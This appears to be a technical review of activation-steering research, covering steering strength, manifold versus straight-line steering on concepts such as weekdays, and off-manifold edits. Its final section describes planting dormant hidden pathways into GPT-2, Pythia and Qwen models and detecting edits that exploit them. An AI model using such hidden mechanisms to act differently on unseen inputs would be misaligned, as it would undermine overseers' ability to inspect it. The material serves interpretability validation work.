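For example, take two coordinates with G = diag(100, 1), q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1. A step along q is (0.5, 0.5) and produces a divergence of 12.6. The best edit is about (0.01, 0.99) and produces a divergence of 0.5. Its Euclidean length is 40% greater, but it changes the concept score by the same amount and disturbs the rest of the output far less. This also suggests why sharp removal might help. The formula shrinks each component of q in proportion to its eigenvalue, and sharp removal is a cruder version that deletes 15 components and leaves the rest unchanged.

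In GPT-2 Small, G differed from the nearest multiple of the identity matrix by more than 97% at every layer tested. This number sounds more dramatic than it is. It comes from

√(1 − P/d), where P = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

λ runs over the eigenvalues of G, and d is the number of coordinates, here 768. If edits had equal effects along half of all directions and none along the rest, the deviation would already be 71%. With equal effects along 38 directions, it would be 97.5%.

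The effective dimension, which is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues scaled to sum to 1, is easier to interpret. It equals n when n directions have equal effects and the others have none. Its median rose from 18 directions at layer 3 to 131 at layer 11, or from 2.4% to 17% of all directions. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B it was only 3 to 6, but that calculation included only the 50 leading directions. If each prompt has so few sensitive directions, 12 prompts could have around 70 in total, and the 15 that are sharpest on average might change considerably with different prompts.

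### How much the metric helps

*FishBack* compared methods for steering verb forms, for example from "run" to "runs", at the same probability of the new form. It measured each method's side effect as the change in the relative probabilities of all unrelated tokens. Replacing G with the identity matrix increased this side effect by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 and, at early and middle layers, 1.79 in Llama and 2.45 in Qwen. At the deepest layers tested in Llama and Qwen, the advantage of using G was not statistically significant.

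A factor of 1.30 is modest given that the metric deviates from straight-line distance by 97%. One reason is that an error along an insensitive direction has almost no effect, so a vector can point far from the best direction and still work well. The tested edit was also a compromise, because the researchers fixed its cosine with q at 0.3 in GPT-2 and 0.5 in the larger models to guarantee progress towards the target. The contexts were unusually favourable too, because the three most likely next tokens all had to be forms of verbs from the test.

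### A non-Euclidean metric does not imply curved activations

*FishBack* describes ordinary steering as treating activation space as "flat", meaning that a step of a given length changes behaviour equally in every direction. However, a space can be flat even when some directions change behaviour more than others. If the metric G is diag(100, 1) everywhere, multiplying the first coordinate by 10 turns it into the identity matrix. The shortest paths under G are then straight lines, whatever shape the natural activations form. The metric is curved only if G varies from place to place in a way that no change of coordinates can remove.

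A metric can be truly curved even when the activations lie on a flat surface. With three possible tokens, Fisher distance makes the set of all probability distributions part of a sphere, even if the activations that produce them fill a plane. The curvature comes from turning scores into probabilities. Computing G requires only a single activation and the layers after it, so G cannot be used to find where the other natural activations lie.

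Azizi and colleagues compared the two kinds of geometry in one Qwen condition by measuring the overlap between the 15 directions along which activations varied most on Wikipedia text and the 15 sharp directions. The average cosine was 0.077, about the same as for two random subspaces, so the two sets were almost unrelated.

### Where proportional response ends

Steering research often assumes that doubling the strength doubles the effect. The formula from *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* estimates how far along a direction this holds for the loss, using the loss's first three derivatives along that direction. In the two-token example, we can compare the estimate with the exact answer. The table gives the distance at which the change in loss departs from proportionality by 50%.

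| Target's initial probability | Slope | Second derivative | Estimated range | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.010 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.250 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | 0.090 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The estimate understates the range in the second and third rows but overstates it in the first, where terms beyond the third derivative matter. The range also depends on the initial probability. The loss can stop changing in proportion to the strength even without non-linear later layers or curved activations, since the example assumes that the target's score rises in exact proportion to the strength.

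The LessWrong post tested eight real models, two of which were not transformers. At strength 1, about 39 to 100% of inputs failed the linearity test, depending on the model, layer and method. First derivatives captured only 23 to 47% of the actual effect of replacing an activation entirely.

The direction of an edit can remain useful well beyond the range in which the formula predicts the size of its effect. In a small artificial model where *FishBack* could compute the exact optimum, edits were typically 82 to 1,183 times as long as the guaranteed range, but their directions still had cosine similarities of at least 0.997 with the optimal directions.

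For the average prediction error over all text, a proportional range may not exist at all. A perfectly trained model sits at a minimum of this error, so the slope is zero in every direction. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives the increase for small strengths as

½ a² · (average variance of the rates at which token scores change),

which is the quantity in the first term of the steering Hessian. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, who wrote the paper, found the predicted U-shaped curve around zero in eleven language models. At very large strengths, the error levelled off, since normalisation leaves almost nothing of the prompt beside the added vector. How often a concept appeared in generated text mostly followed an S-shaped curve, which is roughly proportional only in the middle.

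Other dose-response studies find that too much steering can undo the effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tried strengths from 1 to 20. Expression of most traits peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. A minority, mostly formatting or style traits, benefited from stronger steering. The decline doesn't necessarily contradict the S-shaped curve, because the studies used different traits and scoring methods.

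These strengths don't carry over to other papers. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) added a vector at every layer, and answers turned into gibberish at strengths above 0.4.

The effect of raising an edit's strength parameter also depends on how the edit uses it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that in Qwen3.6-27B, uniform steering moved activations further from their unsteered values as the strength rose, while two methods that control the shift more closely kept this distance comparatively steady. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) scales the keys in the attention mechanism instead of adding a vector, and the effect reached its maximum almost as soon as scaling began. Changing the number of edited layers gave much finer control.

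Researchers can choose a steering strength without assuming that behaviour changes in proportion to it. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes steering models to switch between options at a chosen point in lottery and ultimatum games. The researchers tried a coarse grid of strengths, then repeatedly halved the most promising interval. This method requires only that behaviour keep moving in one direction as strength increases within the interval, so the search has to stay below the strength at which the effect begins to decline.

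## Steering along a curve compared with steering along a straight line

The steering strength sets how far an edit moves along a straight line, but an edit can also follow a curve. A straight edit and a curved one can start and end at the same activations, so comparing them requires running the model at points in between. *Curveball Steering* and *PersonaManifold* compared the two on behaviours and personalities, where nobody knows the correct intermediate output. The correct intermediate output is clearer for days of the week, since Tuesday and Wednesday come between Monday and Thursday.

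### One curve through the activations, another through the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They did this for weekdays, months, letters and ages, and built two curves for each:

1. Record the activation at layer 28 of 32, at the last token of the question, just before the model answers.
2. Average the activations of all questions with the same correct answer. This gives one point per day, month, letter or age.
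3. Reduce the points to 64 coordinates with PCA and fit a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through each of them in order. The curve closes on itself for weekdays and months and stays open for letters and ages.
4. Fit a second curve through the average outputs. An output here is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for all other tokens together.

The second curve is the behaviour manifold. The team fitted it after replacing each probability with its square root. The Hellinger distance between two distributions is the straight-line distance between their lists of square roots, divided by √2. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

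Steering replaces the activation at the last token with a point on a path. The straight path from one average, h₀, to another, h₁, is

(1 − t)·h₀ + t·h₁, with t running from 0 to 1.

Manifold steering takes the same kind of average of positions along the curve, u₀ and u₁, and then converts the result into an activation:

s((1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁).

Before steering, the team correlated distances along the activation curve with distances along the output curve to check whether they were proportional. They then repeated the check using straight-line distances between activations.

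| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The comparison itself produces part of this result. Both curves pass through the same points in the same order, so lengths along them grow together almost regardless of the spacing. If the 90 steps between ages varied independently on the two curves, by half their average length, the correlation would still typically be about 0.98 or higher. The last column also compares different kinds of distance, since it uses a straight line between activations but an arc between outputs. Straight-line distances between outputs level off as well, because two confident answers with no probability in common are at distance 1 whether they are three years apart or thirty.

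### How far the outputs stray

In the steering experiment, the team placed 50 points along both the curve and the straight line between each pair of values, using up to 50 pairs per task. They inserted these points into 16 prompts and recorded the outputs. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday in turn. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-neighbouring days, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single day.

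To put a number on this, Wurgaft and colleagues defined an energy. At each point on the path, they took the output p and the nearest distribution q on the behaviour manifold, and added up

−log( Σ √(pᵢqᵢ) )

over the 50 points. The sum inside the logarithm is the overlap between the two distributions, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. Dividing the energy by 50 and undoing the logarithm gives a typical overlap, which is easier to interpret.

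| Task | Energy, curve | Energy, line | Typical overlap, curve | Typical overlap, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 95.3% | 87.0% |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 90.1% | 76.4% |

Averaged over the tasks, the energy is 2.8 times lower along the curve than along the straight line. For weekdays and months, though, steering along the straight line also keeps the outputs close to the behaviour manifold for most of the way. The difference is much larger for letters and ages.

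The evidence that the answers came in the right order comes from the plotted probabilities, because a path can have low energy without following that order. A path that stayed on Monday and then jumped to Thursday would have almost no energy, and so would an edit that did nothing.

The energy also depends on which outputs count as natural between two days. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind much of this work, describes seven clusters in the outputs as well as the activations, so most of the behaviour manifold is also interpolated. An even split between Monday and Tuesday lies close to this manifold and adds almost no energy, whereas an even split between Monday and Thursday has an overlap of about 71% with the nearest point on it. This is partly justified, because the model gives its leftover probability mostly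 to neighbouring days, but that doesn't show that it ever produces an even split on these questions.

Linear steering also replaced the whole activation, while manifold steering replaced only the 64 PCA coordinates and kept the rest from the original prompt. This difference probably isn't the main reason for the result. There were only 49 weekday questions and 48 letter questions, and 49 points span at most 48 dimensions around their mean. The PCA coordinates should therefore hold everything that differs between the questions in those two tasks, provided that the 16 prompts came from the same set. The energy ratios for weekdays (2.7) and letters (2.9) were similar to those for months (3.0) and ages (2.6), where the difference in what was replaced could have an effect.

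### Working backwards from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues then reversed the experiment. They chose 20 target outputs along the behaviour manifold and searched for a path of activations that would produce them. The targets did not specify where the activation curve was. The search started from the straight line and adjusted ten points, each with 32 coordinates, to minimise the squared Hellinger distance between the model's outputs and the targets. They call the result the pullback path.

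To compare the two, they calculated

R² = 1 − (squared distances from the pullback path to the curve) / (squared spread of the pullback path around its own mean),

which is 1 if the path lies on the curve. For weekdays, the pullback path scored 0.77, against 0.42 for the straight line. Months scored 0.75 against 0.32, and letters 0.78 against 0.23. Ages had the weakest recovery, 0.47 against 0.24.

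So producing this sequence of outputs requires leaving the straight line roughly in the direction of the curve. The recovery is only partial, and R² does not account for directions in which the curve hardly extends. For three of the tasks, the search also had to penalise changes in the activations' length to avoid drifting towards very long ones. This fits the algebra of null directions, by which many different activations can produce nearly the same output.

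The test provides little evidence about the stretches between neighbouring days. The targets from Monday to Thursday include the typical outputs for Tuesday and Wednesday. An activation that produces the Tuesday output has to resemble the Tuesday average in whatever directions the last few layers respond to, so the path would have to pass near that average even if the model had seven separate states and nothing in between.

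### A grid and a car

Two more experiments in the same paper test whether the result extends beyond one-dimensional lists of words. The first assigns ordinary nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the 25 points of a 5-by-5 grid. The prompt is a random walk of 2,048 words on this grid, and the model has to infer which words can follow which. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth surface through the average activation for each word, using the words' grid positions as coordinates.

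Steering along one coordinate of this surface moved the model's predictions across the grid in order and barely changed their position in the other direction, whereas steering along a straight line made the predictions jump. Distances along the activation surface correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output surface, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. For a larger 9-by-9 grid wrapped into a cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81. These positions exist only in the prompt, so the arrangement can't come from how the nouns relate to each other in the training text. However, the grid is still a set of separate points, and the researchers supplied the coordinates.

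The second experiment uses a continuous quantity, the position of a car in a simple simulation called Mountain Car. The car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The team trained a small network to predict the next video frame, and fitted a curve through the average activations for about 100 narrow ranges of the car's position. Steering along the curve from −0.4 to 0.4 produced frames in which the car moved smoothly up the hill. With steering along the straight line, the car became blurred or ambiguous midway and then jumped to its destination.

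The frames are the best evidence here, because the numerical results depend on an unusual definition of behaviour. The team defined it as a distribution over positions, calculated from the distances between an activation and the average activation for each position, rather than using the network's output. Distances along the activation and behaviour curves correlate at 0.996, but the behaviour curve is itself calculated from the activation curve. The same caveat applies to the reverse search, which ended an average of 0.29 units from the activation curve, compared with 2.22 for the straight line.

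### Halfway between two normal distributions

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied another continuous quantity, the mean of a normal distribution, in a language model. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of whole numbers drawn from the distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched that distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a smooth curve.

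They then took last-layer activations for a mean of 300 and added half the difference between the averages for 700 and 300. The output should have been a normal distribution around 500 with the same spread. Its mean reached 500, but its variance was much too large. Steering along a spline through the averages kept the spread closer to 100. The paper shows these results in a plot but doesn't give a number for the excess variance.

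The failure is surprising at the last layer, because the straight edit ought to be exactly right there. The log-probability of a number x under a normal distribution is

(μ/σ²)·x − x²/(2σ²) + a constant.

With σ fixed, the first term is proportional to the mean μ, and no other term that affects the output depends on μ (the constant doesn't affect it). The scores for exact normal distributions therefore lie on a straight line, and the point halfway between the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same σ. At the last layer, scores are a linear function of the rescaled activation. Rescaling lengthens the halfway activation, which could only narrow the resulting distribution.

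The excess must then come from the model's outputs not being exactly normal, and a small departure is enough to produce it. If the model spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 999, the standard deviation of each starting distribution rises only from 100 to about 105. The standard deviation at the halfway point is about 190, because averaging log-probabilities gives considerable weight to the tails. Whether Llama's tails look like this is unknown, but curvature of this kind could reflect how the model treats very unlikely numbers more than how it represents a mean.

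Sarfati and colleagues also found that adding the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new standard deviation didn't reproduce the true activations. This mismatch can also occur without curvature. In the formula, μ is divided by σ², so the shift for a given change of mean depends on the spread, even though all the scores lie in one plane.

This model sometimes produces broad output distributions without steering. When the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's own distribution became much wider and took about 300 tokens to settle. Steering along a straight line produces a distribution outside the family whose standard deviation is 100, but the model produces similar distributions while its estimate is changing.

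### Finding the path without labels

Fitting a spline requires knowing the answer to each prompt and the order of the answers. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, tried to avoid needing this information. They trained an encoder that converts activations into short codes, so that the distance between two codes matches the Hellinger distance between the corresponding outputs. Training requires a list of possible answers, such as the seven day names, but no labels for the prompts. They then steered along the shortest path under the encoder's measure of distance, finding this path by adjusting 50 points between fixed ends.

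They tested it on the same four tasks in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Their energies are on a different scale from those of Wurgaft and colleagues, so the values can be compared only within the table. The last two columns give the probability of the target answer at the end of the path.

| Task | Energy, line | Energy, spline | Energy, learned path | Target, line and spline | Target, learned path |
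|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1014 | 0.1011 | 0.0085 | 4.9% | 20.2% |
| Months | 0.1116 | 0.1152 | 0.0456 | 12.8% | 46.7% |
| Letters | 0.0261 | 0.0232 | 0.0352 | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Ages | 0.1882 | 0.2076 | 0.5308 | 13.8% | 78.5% |

The learned path has the lowest energy on weekdays and months and the highest on letters and ages. The line and the spline are almost indistinguishable. The earlier experiment treated them differently, but here both replaced only 64 PCA coordinates, and without that difference most of the spline's advantage disappears.

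That doesn't refute the earlier result, because neither the line nor the spline steered properly. On weekdays, both ended with the target day as the most likely token in only 29% of cases, probably because Oozeer and colleagues used 21 paraphrases of each weekday question. The 64 coordinates no longer capture all the differences among the resulting 1,029 prompts, so the part of the activation that the edit leaves unchanged may still favour the original answer.

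The learned path replaces the whole activation, so its stronger effect may come from that rather than from its shape. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal and leave the missing control, a straight line that also replaces the whole activation, to future work. For the days of the week, they also computed the exact pullback metric by differentiating through the remaining layers. The resulting path differed from the one obtained with the encoder by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. This supports the encoder as an approximation, though the two paths would also agree if both stayed close to the straight line.

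### Steps instead of a smooth transition

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues challenged the idea that the weekday curve is continuous. They built the curve in the same way, from seven averages and a closed spline, but steered at layer 2 and at the weekday's own token, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Their edit was

h + s(u) − c,

where c is the average for the day in the sentence and s(u) is the target point on the curve. Whatever else the activation encodes about the sentence stays in place.

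With equal steps around the curve, the output and the late activations changed slowly near each day and rapidly between days, so the response resembled a staircase with seven plateaus. The contrast between slow and rapid change grew from layer to layer, which is consistent with the earlier plateau studies.

The seven sensitivity minima, one at each day, are much shallower when averaged over all directions. The contrast falls from 3.7-fold along the curve to 1.12 in Llama, from 6.68 to 1.30 in Mistral 7B, and from 1.34 to 1.01 in GPT-2 XL, which shows almost no pattern outside the direction of the curve. Excluding the weekday names from the output probabilities also weakened the pattern in Llama, but the seven peaks remained.

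Gupta and colleagues accept that low sensitivity is an uncertain sign that an activation is natural, since nobody fully understands what causes plateaus. A spline might also be a poor guess at where intermediate activations would lie, if there were any. The staircase still makes this curve hard to use for gradual steering at an early layer, because moving along most of the curve has little effect and the changes come in abrupt jumps.

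### Two different rings

The two studies differ in more than the layer.

| | Wurgaft and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 28 | Mainly 2 |
| Token | The last one before the answer | The name of the day |
| What the ring encodes there | The answer | The day in the text |
| Prompts | Sums with days | Short sentences, then the same sums |
| Comparison | Curve and straight line | Different points on one curve |
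| Measure | Distance from the behaviour manifold | Change in outputs and late activations per step |

Gupta and colleagues repeated their test on the arithmetic questions, which helps to separate these differences. The staircase appeared again when they steered the named day at layer 2, so their choice of sentences doesn't explain it. When they steered the last token at layer 28, the transition was smooth, as in the original experiment. Steering the last token at layer 2 can't show whether the token or the layer makes the difference, because the model hasn't computed the answer by then. Decoding the answer from that token at layer 2 succeeded 12% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

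The papers therefore agree that the seven averages form a ring in calendar order and that moving around the late ring changes the answer smoothly. Gupta and colleagues didn't compare the curve with a straight line, so their results don't contradict the lower energy of manifold steering at layer 28.

They dispute what the smoothness means. Few layers remain after layer 28, so a gradual change in the activation there becomes a gradual change in the scores without much processing. After layer 2, the rest of the network could treat a point between Monday and Tuesday as intermediate, but it mostly treats it as one day or the other. However, the named day is always one of seven tokens, so the model has had no reason to learn what lies between them. The answer can be uncertain, so step-like changes along the first ring don't show that the second ring is equally discrete.

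### Is there anything between the days?

If the arcs between days represented something, some ordinary inputs should produce activations on them. Inputs that mention a time of day are the obvious candidates, because Engels and colleagues found small shifts for phrases such as "very late on Monday".

Gupta and colleagues measured how far explicit clock times shifted a day's position on the ring. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, so if the ring encoded time continuously, the position would have to shift by roughly 25° in each direction from midday. The largest shift was 6.3°, and remarks about the weather, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. About 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring.

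They also tested whether the model uses the small shift. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. For comparison, they took the direction that separates late from early times and removed its component along the ring. An edit of the same length along the resulting direction moved the prediction by 1.8 hours one way and 1.1 hours the other. The model therefore encodes the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

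Uncertainty between two days is a better candidate, since manifold steering produces that kind of output. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation at the full stop moved towards the centre of the ring, not around it, as the two days became more equally likely. At an even split, it was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day with certainty. For adjacent days, however, the two clusters are too close together to separate cleanly.

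Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar result. They asked the larger Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days, which made its answers less certain, and grouped the averages by the number of days added. Each group formed its own ring, and the rings together formed a curved, cylinder-like shape. Steering around any one of the first three rings kept the days in order, with more uncertainty in each successive ring. In both studies, uncertainty depends mostly on which ring the activation is on, or how far out it is, rather than on its angle.

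The last search used 32,799 excerpts of ordinary web text, each ending in the name of a day. The activations separate into seven clusters only after the researchers subtract the shift caused by the preceding words, which they estimate by averaging the activations over seven versions of each excerpt that differ in the final day. This subtraction would not hide a context that rotated the activation towards the next day. But the researchers recorded each activation at the final token, which names a definite day, so uncertainty between Monday and Tuesday, for example, is unlikely to appear there.

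### What a smoother route is evidence for

Steering along a curve can work better than steering along a straight line even if the network doesn't use the curve for anything. For example, suppose that on the idealised weekday circle, each day's score is 8 times the dot product between the activation and that day's position, and a softmax converts the scores to probabilities with no further layers. When the activation is at Monday's position, Monday has a probability of 91% and each neighbouring day about 4.5%.

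| Halfway from Monday to Thursday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the circle | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| On the straight line | 36.2% | 36.2% | 10.8% | 10.8% |

The straight path passes close to the centre, where all seven scores are small, so the output is less decisive. Manifold steering would have the lower energy here. Yet the example contains only seven fixed directions and a linear readout, with no mechanism that follows the circle or represents a position on it. (It doesn't reproduce the jumps in the real model, whose seven averages aren't confined to a plane.)

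A path of three straight segments, from Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and Wednesday to Thursday, works almost as well as the circle. Midway along the first segment, Monday and Tuesday each have a probability of 49.6%, compared with 49.8% at the corresponding point on the circle. Almost all the benefit of following the circle therefore comes from passing through the days in between. None of the experiments includes such a path, though it would be an easy control to add. With 91 ages, a spline and a chain of short segments would presumably be even harder to tell apart.

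At a late layer, steering along a path through the average activations for intermediate answers produces those answers in order, while steering along a straight line between distant answers often doesn't. This makes the path useful for steering and is causal evidence that those averages carry the answer. It also suggests that adding half the vector between two distant values may not produce the value halfway between them.

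To use a continuous curve, the model would also have to produce activations along the whole curve on natural inputs, and later layers would have to treat a small movement along it as a small change in the concept. The car's position satisfies the first condition, because the simulation supplies every position in the range. For weekdays, the evidence at the named day is against both conditions, and there is little evidence at the answer. The circle's role in the arithmetic is also doubtful. Gupta and colleagues cite *Arithmetic in the wild*, a 2026 paper by several of the manifold-steering researchers, as evidence that a model can arrange cyclic concepts in a circle without using the circle to compute. According to the paper's title, Llama uses base-10 addition for such questions.

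A more direct test of the answer ring would use questions that make the model uncertain between two neighbouring days, such as sums with large numbers. The interpolated part of the curve would correspond to activations the model produces itself if individual activations before the answer lay along the arc from Monday to Tuesday, but not if they stayed in the direction of one day or the other and only moved towards the centre of the ring.

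## Whether preserved behaviour means preserved computation

Most of the steering experiments so far judged an edit by the model's output. In the toy circuit of Grant and colleagues, an edit passed this test even though its whole score came from a unit that no natural input activates. They call this kind of departure from natural activations pernicious. A departure is harmless if it does not affect the computation that follows.

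### Harmless and pernicious departures

Let ψ be the computation that follows an edit, and let X be a set of natural activations. The behavioural null space contains every change v for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X.

This is a stricter condition than belonging to the null space of the Jacobian, because the result must stay exactly the same for a change of that size, at every activation in X. If ψ runs to the output, the layers in between may still change, so an edit that doesn't affect a claim about the output can still undermine a claim about a particular layer.

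Pernicious departures take two forms. The edit may activate a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or group of units that is inactive on natural inputs. Or it may cause a dormant change, which has no visible effect in the contexts that the experimenter tried but alters behaviour in others. In the extended toy circuit, the network picks the highest of three scores:

- A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃
- B = 0.25
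- C = u₃ + c − 1

Here the u's are the outputs of the three units and c is a signal from elsewhere in the network. On natural activations u₃ is 0, so the network chooses class C only if c exceeds a threshold of at least 1.25. The pernicious edit sets u₃ to 0.5, and then any c above 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tried only weak signals would see class A every time and miss this change.

Grant and colleagues describe a harmless departure from natural activations, in which a subspace affects the output only through its sign. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b, which are always equal on natural inputs and range from 1 to 5. Later layers use the value of a but only the sign of b. Copying b from (1, 1) into (5, 5) gives (5, 1). No natural input produces this activation, but the output stays the same because b is still positive.

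Grant and colleagues place this example in the behavioural null space, which is right only for some choices of X. The edit lowers b by 4, which is safe at (5, 5) but would make b negative at (1, 1). Their practical test for harmlessness has the same problem. It takes the part of the edited activation that lies off a plane fitted to its natural neighbours, adds that part to other natural activations, and rejects the edit if any of their outputs change. Here the plane is a line, and the part off it is (2, −2). Adding that to (1, 1) gives (3, −1), so the test would reject a harmless edit. They do say that the test is approximate and that the null space doesn't contain every harmless departure.

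### How often edits leave the natural activations

Activation patching copies all or part of one input's activation into another's. Grant and colleagues prove that copying single coordinates between some pairs of natural activations gives a result outside the natural set, unless that set contains every combination of the coordinates' values. For example, if the natural activations fill a circle of radius r, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle at 1.41r from the centre. The proof shows that such pairs exist but not that they are common.

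They also measured departures from natural activations under three standard methods: adding a mean-difference vector, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains a subspace so that copying it from one activation to another produces the answer that a hypothesis predicts. The experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct for the first two methods and another Llama-based model for DAS. They compared sets of activations using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the edited activations differed from the natural ones they were meant to imitate by more than natural activations differ among themselves. Because this distance compares whole sets, it doesn't give the share of edits that depart.

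Their remedy adds a term to the DAS training loss that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In the language model, a small weight on this term reduced the departures without lowering the success rate. In a small synthetic classifier, training on this term alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.007, against 0.032 for ordinary DAS, with success above 99% for both. The resulting subspaces also worked better on classes left out of training.

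Closeness to an average doesn't guarantee normal computation, though. In the toy circuit, the average of the two natural class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0 and so isn't in class A. The normal and pernicious edits both lie 0.5 from this average, and moving them all the way to it would undo both. Grant and colleagues accept that shrinking departures lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't remove it.

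### The subspace-patching illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already shown that patching a subspace can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that is dormant on natural inputs. In a made-up example, the activation has three coordinates, (h₁, h₂, h₃), and the model's score is 2h₂ + h₃. Natural inputs give (−1, 0, −1) for the negative class and (1, 0, 1) for the positive class.

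The coordinate h₁ distinguishes the classes perfectly but does not affect the score. Changing h₂ would have a strong effect, but h₂ is the same for every input. The model uses h₃ to tell the classes apart. Suppose we copy the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0) from a positive activation into a negative one. The two components differ because h₁ differs, but copying the component also changes h₂. The result is (0, 1, −1), with a score of exactly 1, the natural score of the positive class. An experimenter would conclude that the model represents the class along the diagonal, although h₃ still has its old value.

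In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed how common such cases are in practice, according to Liu and Chen's summary of the exchange. Liu and Chen also cite the reply for the point that a surprising success may not be an illusion, because the genuine signal for a concept may extend beyond a few main directions. A patch that avoids those directions can then still act through the model's own mechanism. The constructed cases couldn't show how often the illusion occurs in real networks, because nobody knew which successes there were genuine.

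### Planting the wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen got around this by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, and the other was to choose "he" or "she" after a noun such as "king". Each planted unit computes

max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the input to a later feed-forward block, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly above the largest value that u·x reached on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore silent on all of them. An edit that pushes x further along u switches the unit on, and the unit then shifts the scores of the answers.

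The researchers ran each edit with the planted pathways on and again with them off. They labelled an edit a wrong-mechanism success if it gave the intended answer only with the pathways on. The full study covered about 1.4 million edits, including whole-activation patches, mean-difference vectors at many strengths, and distributed alignment search (DAS).

The toy circuit already shows why distance from the natural activations can't identify these cases. The normal edit and the pernicious edit both end exactly 0.87 from the nearest natural activation, and they differ only in which units respond. A useful test therefore has to look at the later layers. The one Liu and Chen propose, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, works like this:

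1. For each answer, record the range of values that every later feed-forward unit takes on natural prompts with that answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Make the edit and note which answer the model gives.
3. Run the edit again, holding every later unit within its natural range for that answer.
4. Measure how much of the margin between the two answers disappears, as a fraction of a typical natural margin.

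In the toy circuit, unit 3 is always 0 on natural class A inputs. Holding it at 0 removes the entire score of the pernicious edit and doesn't affect the normal edit.

The table compares detectors by the probability that they rank a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine success. Guessing gives 0.5. Each entry is the range over the four models and two tasks. "Visible" pathways push some units outside their natural ranges. "In-range" pathways spread their effect over 128 existing units and keep each within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural.

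| Detector | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Harmlessness test of Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Holding later units in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after projection onto nearby natural activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations often did worse than chance at separating genuine successes from those that used the wrong mechanism, because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Distance did better than chance across all edits, including the failures. It is therefore some evidence that an edit may activate something unusual, but a poor guide to which successes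 to trust.

The high scores for visible pathways come partly from the design of the test. One group of planted units has a natural range of exactly zero, so the detector switches them off, and the experimenters did almost the same thing to obtain the labels. The in-range pathways are a fairer test, and the detector scored at most 0.70 on them in the three larger models. Projection raised the scores in those models to between 0.73 and 0.85, except for pronouns in Qwen, where it was no better than guessing. The results also depend on the hardware. The same GPT-2 configuration produced 246 wrong-mechanism successes on one graphics processor and 66 on another, and the detector's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

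Methods that search for an effective direction are especially likely to use hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100% of DAS successes depended mainly on visible planted pathways when these were present in training. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that genuinely carry the answer, at least 92% of its remaining successes on visible pathways came from the planted ones, even with the penalty.

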